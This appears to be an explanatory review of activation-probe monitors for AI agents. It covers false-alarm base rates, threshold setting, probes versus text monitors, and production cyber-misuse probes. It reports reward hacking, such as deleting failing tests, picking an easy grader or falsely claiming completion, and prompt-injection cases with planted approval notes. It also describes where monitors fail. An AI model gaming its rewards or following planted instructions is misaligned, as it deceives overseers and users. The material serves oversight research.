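Suppose one run in 1,000 goes wrong, and an alarm goes off in 90% of the bad runs and 1% of the good ones. Out of 100,000 runs, 100 are bad, and the alarm goes off in 90 of them. It also goes off in 999 of the 99,900 good runs. Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, or about one in twelve, come from bad runs.

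If *b* is the share of runs that are bad, *c* the share of bad runs that the alarm catches and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = bc / (bc + (1 − b)f)

Catching every bad run would barely help, because only one alarm in eleven would be real. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would make almost half of them real. When bad runs are rare, lowering the false-alarm rate matters much more than catching the last few percent of bad runs.

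AUROC doesn't reveal this problem because it doesn't depend on how rare bad runs are, and it covers all thresholds, including many that would produce far too many false alarms.

### From a score to an alarm

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, examines what it takes to turn a probe with a good AUROC into a usable alarm. The first step is to decide what counts as one case. A monitor may read an agent's activations many times during a task, and each reading is another chance for a false alarm. If each of *n* independent readings has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

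1 − (1 − 0.05)ⁿ

If each reading has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the readings are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm during a task is 23% for five readings, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. Readings from the same task are rarely independent, so the true figure for ten could be anywhere from 5% to 50%. The overseer therefore has to measure the false alarm rate on whole tasks.

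A threshold for a false-alarm rate of 5% per task can be set as follows:

1. Collect harmless tasks that played no part in training the probe.
2. For each task, keep only its highest score.
3. Choose one of these scores as the threshold, so that there is 95% confidence that no more than 5% of new harmless tasks will exceed it.
4. Fix the threshold and test it on new tasks.

Step 3 requires at least 59 independent harmless tasks. If the threshold is the highest score among them, more than 5% of harmless tasks in general would score above it only if all 59 came from the lowest-scoring 95%. The chance of that is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. With fewer tasks, even the highest score isn't a safe enough threshold. By the same calculation, a false-alarm rate of 1% requires 299 tasks, and the 0.1% in the example above requires 2,995. Repeated attempts at one task don't count as separate tasks.

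Gao tried this with four kinds of prediction: whether a user's request involved high stakes, whether Llama-3.2-3B would refuse a request, whether a Qwen2.5-7B agent would follow an instruction planted by an attacker in tool output it had just read (a prompt injection), and whether a browser agent would fail its task. The table shows the results for thresholds meant to keep false alarms below 5% and 10%.

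| Prediction | AUROC | Caught at 5% setting | False alarms | Caught at 10% setting | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes | 0.957 | 64% | 0.7% | 74% | 2.3% |
| Refusal | 0.935 | 72% | 2.4% | 78% | 9.1% |
| Following a planted instruction, last token | 0.803 | 5% | 0% | 53% | 18.7% |
| Following a planted instruction, average of all tokens | 0.922 | 0% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Browser task failure | 0.874 | No threshold possible | – | No threshold possible | – |

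(The monitors in the first two rows also use the text. The AUROC of 0.922 is for single attempts, while the detection rates in that row are for cases of ten attempts each.)

The monitor with an AUROC of 0.922 ranked most pairs of harmful and harmless cases correctly, but it caught none of the 38 harmful cases at the 5% setting. Its threshold had to be near the top of the scores for harmless cases, and no harmful case scored above it.

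The last-token monitor had a different problem, raising false alarms in 14 of 75 cases at the 10% setting. If the new tasks had been like those used to set the threshold, there would have been only a 0.2% chance of that many. The threshold no longer fit because the tasks had changed, which will also happen when users give an agent new kinds of work. For the browser agent, there were only 23 independent kinds of harmless task, too few for either setting, so the monitor raised no alarms.

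These tests are small. Gao planned for at least 40 harmful cases of planted instructions but got 38, and both agent experiments used activations from a single layer of one 7-billion-parameter model. Even so, the tests show why an AUROC alone isn't enough to justify an alarm.

Improving an alarm can lower its AUROC. Gao retrained the refusal monitor to do well at low false-alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. Gao tried this after seeing the test results, and a similar attempt for the 5% setting made detection worse, so the method needs more testing.

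### What activations add to the text

The model computes its activations from the text, as Gao points out, so anyone with the full text and a copy of the model could in principle recompute them. In practice, a probe is useful if it finds something that an affordable reader of the text would miss.

In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested part of this question. In one task, models judged whether the writer of an online anecdote was in the wrong, after the user had hinted at an answer. In another, an agent decided whether to accept a proposed code change, and the tool's output contained a planted note claiming that a human reviewer had already approved the change. The models answered with a single letter and no reasoning.

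The researchers also ran each case without the hint or note. For the cases where the model gave the answer that the hint or note called for, a monitor had to detect whether the model would have answered differently without it. The monitor was a small set of extra weights added to the model. These weights became active only after the exchange had ended, so the monitor could read the stored activations without changing them.

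As controls, the researchers trained the same kind of monitor on activations from altered versions of each exchange. One version paraphrased the exchange, another put all of it into a single user message, and a third kept it word for word but began with a notice that it was a replay. The table gives each monitor's AUROC.

| Source of the prediction | Hints, four models | Planted note, Qwen3-14B | Planted note, Gemma 4 12B |
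|---|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 0.96–0.98 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Replay with a notice | 0.95–0.97 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Exchange packed into one message | 0.95–0.97 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Paraphrase | 0.87–0.91 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Answer margin | 0.92–0.96 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Asking the model, without training | 0.64–0.80 | 0.46 | 0.57 |

The original activations beat the strongest control by at most 0.014. For Gemma 4 12B on the hints, the gain was too uncertain to rule out zero. An overseer with a transcript and a copy of the model could therefore monitor a run afterwards almost as well as during it. But every control used the same model's activations, so the experiment doesn't show that a separate model reading only the text would do as well.

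The original activations helped more in the 13 to 17% of test cases where paraphrasing changed whether the hint had affected the answer. All the methods did worse on these cases, which makes sense because the meaning of the text doesn't determine what the model will do, and the exact computation matters more.

The answer margin (the gap in log probability between the two answers) needs no training. If the model only slightly preferred the hinted answer, it would probably have answered differently without the hint. The margin nearly matched the trained monitors on hints. On the planted note, it was close to guessing for Qwen3-14B but was the best method for Gemma. It was also less reliable where paraphrasing made a difference, with an AUROC up to 0.275 lower than in other cases. Output probabilities were also a strong baseline in Lee's experiments on objections, so any test of a commitment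 probe should include them.

Oldfield and colleagues also trained monitors to predict, before the model saw a hint, whether the hint would change its answer. This is closer to an early warning. In Qwen3-14B, the original activations again outperformed the controls.

Other comparisons with text-only predictors have had mixed results. Oldfield and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 that found little or no benefit from activations. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, text-only methods did as well on tests of factual recall as methods that translate activations into words. *Would This Change Your Answer?* found that access to activations didn't improve predictions of how a model would respond to a changed prompt. Ashuach and colleagues found that a probe could predict whether a model would answer a question correctly even when the probe was given only the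 activations for a description of the question's nouns and names.

Gao's experiments show larger gains in some cases. At the 5% setting, adding activations to a text-only monitor raised the share of high-stakes requests caught from 38% to 64%, and the share of refusals caught from 61% to 72%. For planted instructions, the share caught fell from 5% to 3%, a difference of one case. The text-only monitor for high-stakes requests used only simple features of the wording, so a language model might have closed much of that gap. The text-only monitor for refusals also used predictions from a 14-billion-parameter model, so the smaller gain there is more convincing.

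### Reward hacking and the actions available

Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure of success without doing what the measure is meant to reward. Deleting a failing test is a typical example.

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) tried to detect reward hacking while a model is writing. They fine-tuned Qwen, Llama and Falcon models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on ordinary instructions, examples of reward hacking, or mixtures of the two. Their monitor uses features from a sparse autoencoder to give every token a probability of reward hacking. It averages these probabilities over four layers and over the reasoning, or over the answer if there is no reasoning.

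The monitor learned only from the versions trained entirely on one kind of data, but its readings for the mixed versions generally rose with the share of hacking examples. The researchers compared its classifications with GPT-4o's judgements of the finished answers. For the versions trained on some hacking examples, the F1 score, which combines the share of hacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, ranged from 0.76 to 0.96.

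The signal's timing depended on the model. In Llama, it was strongest early in the reasoning and then faded. In Qwen, it grew towards the end. In Falcon, it rose late if the training data contained few hacking examples and was steadier if there were many. A rule that waits for a rising signal would therefore suit Qwen but miss much of what happens in Llama.

Wilhelm and colleagues give limited evidence for describing their monitor as an early warning. They trained it to distinguish the tokens of a hacking version of the model from those of a harmless version, so a high reading at the start may show only which version is running, not that the model is about to attempt a hack. They also didn't compare it with a monitor that reads the text as it appears, so they can't say how much sooner the activations would have revealed the problem.

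The follow-up study, Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, tested what the readings mean once a model can act. The agents played a text-based household game that offered ways to cheat, such as choosing an easy grader or claiming that a task was complete. These are the results for the five versions of Qwen:

| Share of hacking examples in training | Average reading | Steps in which the agent chose the easy grader |
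|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.495 | 0.1% |
| 5% | 0.816 | 0.3% |
| 10% | 0.283 | 2.5% |
| 50% | 0.894 | 22.5% |
| 100% | 0.966 | 1.0% |

The version with the highest reading rarely cheated, while the one with the lowest reading cheated more often, and far more often than the harmless version. (The paper reports an overall cheating rate of 45% for the 50% version, but this seems to count each action twice, because it would mean about 274 cheating steps for this version alone, and the paper reports only 184 across all five.) The fully hack-trained versions of Llama and Falcon had average readings of 0.75 and 0.999, yet the paper reports a cheating rate of zero for both.

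Wilhelm and Kao conclude that a high reading indicates a general tendency, which leads to a risky action only in some situations. An agent inclined to choose an easy grader can't do so if none is available. But this can't fully explain the table, because all five versions played the same game with the same opportunities. A model trained entirely on written examples of reward hacking may have learned to write in their style without learning to recognise the equivalent move in a game.

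The researchers then predicted each agent's next action from information available one step earlier. For bad actions in general, the readings alone had an AUROC of 0.565. Adding the model's uncertainty about its next tokens and facts about the situation, such as the previous action and whether cheating was possible, raised this to 0.667. For cheating, the readings alone did slightly better than the full combination (0.769 against 0.756).

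Even the better result would produce many false alarms. Flagging the 20% of steps with the highest risk scores, based on the readings alone, would catch 68% of the cheating. But cheating followed only 184 of 7,322 steps, so about one flag in twelve would be followed by cheating, the same as in the invented example. About three quarters of the cheating came from the 50% version, so the predictor may partly have learned to recognise that version. The readings didn't consistently rise before risky actions, so an overseer would have no clear moment to step in.

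### Predicting a failure and preventing it

An accurate warning can still make things worse if the response disrupts runs that would have gone well. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *The Intervention Paradox* with a small language model trained to predict, from an agent's steps so far, whether the agent would fail. Its predictions had an AUROC of 0.94 on new tasks. The model isn't an activation probe, but a probe would have the same problem.

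When the predicted chance of failure exceeded 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, this lowered the success rate of an agent using MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to between 35 and 39%. The best version of the intervention left the success rate unchanged with GLM-4.7 and lowered it by about two percentage points with Qwen3-8B.

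The researchers explain the difference with three quantities. Let *p* be the share of tasks the agent would fail without help, *r* the share of those that the intervention rescues, and *d* the share of would-be successes that it ruins. Then

change in success rate = p·r − (1 − p)·d

The intervention helps only if p > d / (r + d), where p is the share of runs that would fail without it, r is the share of those failures it rescues, and d is the share of would-be successes it ruins. If an agent usually succeeds, p is small, so the intervention can ruin more runs than it rescues.

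Vasudev and colleagues suggest estimating these quantities from about 50 tasks before using an intervention. With Qwen3-8B in the original version of the household game, the intervention turned about 12% of failures into successes and about 56% of successes into failures. It should therefore help only if the agent fails more than 82% of the time. The agent failed 89% of the time, so the formula predicts a gain of about 4.5 percentage points. On the full set of 202 tasks, adding warnings raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. The 56% estimate is rough because an agent that fails 89% of the time succeeds in only five or six of 50 tasks.

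Even perfect predictions would add only an estimated 4 to 8 points with these interventions, so a better probe can't make up for an agent that handles interruptions badly.

This formula treats every failure as equally bad. If an agent might delete a company's database, an overseer could reasonably accept ruining many successful runs to prevent it. The overseer could also choose a less disruptive response, such as holding a command until a person has checked it. This ruins few successful runs, and its main drawbacks are the delay and the reviewer's time.

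Steering the model away from the behaviour is another possible response. Wilhelm and Kao subtracted the reward-hacking direction from Qwen's activations, which reduced cheating in the game for some of the mixed versions. Constant steering produced the largest reductions. Steering only when a monitoring score was high had less consistent effects, so using the alarm to trigger steering added little.

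### Probes in production

Companies already use probes to detect harmful requests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, which read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash while it processes a prompt. The results informed probes that Google now uses in public versions of Gemini.

The main difficulty was the length of the prompts. The researchers trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on very long ones, in which a harmful request could come before, after or between large amounts of harmless code. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

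| How the probe combines its token scores | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted average | 88% | 0.0% |
| Highest scores of single tokens | 0% | 44% |
| Highest weighted average over ten neighbouring tokens | 3% | 1.2% |

A harmful request of 100 tokens contributes about 0.01% of a plain average over 900,000 tokens, so its signal almost disappears. Using the highest single-token scores avoids this, but every additional token is another chance for a false alarm, as in Gao's calculation. Averaging over a short window largely solves both problems, because one unusual token can't set off the alarm alone. Training the attention probe on long prompts also worked, missing 1.3% of long attacks, but made training 22 times as expensive.

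Attention probes that predict a model's eventual answer use similar weighted averages, so their results on single responses are a poor guide to how well they would work in an agent run of hundreds of thousands of tokens.

Kramár and colleagues chose each threshold by judging how much each kind of error should count, which an AUROC can't determine. They counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack, since nearly all users are harmless, and a false alarm on a legitimate security question less than half as much as a missed attack.

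The probe can also pass uncertain cases to a language model. When it did this for about 8% of prompts, the combination made fewer weighted errors than either alone, though the error bars were wide. The same approach would help with rare failures. In the example of 100,000 runs, suppose a language model reads the 1,089 runs that set off the alarm, and confirms 90% of the real alarms and 5% of the false ones. That leaves 81 real alarms and about 50 false ones, so about three in five are now real, and the language model reads only 1% of the runs. The result would be worse if the language model tends to make mistakes on the same runs as the probe.

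A second company, Reflection AI, reports a direct comparison between a probe and text monitors. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on the company's 501-billion-parameter model, Beam. They split long agent conversations into chunks, each covering one request, action or explanation, and labelled each chunk. They set each monitor's threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set. On new conversations, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, while Kimi K3, a language model reading the text, caught 72.7%.

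Part of this gap comes from the probe's training rather than its access to activations. The probe was trained on about a million labelled chunks, whereas Kimi K3 was given only a written policy. A language-model judge produced the labels by applying the company's policy, so the probe also learned that judge's tendencies.

On other data, the text monitors raised fewer false alarms. The probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, while three text monitors flagged at most 0.09%, though they scored each session as a whole instead of continuously. On isolated security requests, the probe caught slightly more of the harmful ones than the text monitors did (79% against 75 to 77%) but also flagged more of the harmless ones (5.7% against 2.3 to 3.3%).

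The strongest practical argument for probes is that they add little computation. With 64 simultaneous users, Beam's output slowed by 0.6% when the probe had an extra graphics processor, and by 4.8% when it shared one with the model. Running a second large language model on every step would take far more computation. Alfano and colleagues are considering using probe scores in training, but training a model against a probe can make the probe less reliable.

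These probes detect harmful content rather than how firmly the model is committed. Google's probes read only the prompt, so a request for malware should get a high score whether Gemini is about to help or refuse. Reflection AI's probe also reads the model's responses, and its separate labels let it classify a refusal as harmless. But it detected harmful requests better than harmful help from the model, and a high score during a response can mean that the harmful help has already begun.

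A warning about commitment needs labels that record what the model does after the reading. Gao's refusal monitor meets this condition because it reads the activations before Llama-3.2-3B writes its first token. On 762 requests outside the training data, the monitor caught 71% of refusals at the 5% setting and raised false alarms on 2% of the requests the model answered.
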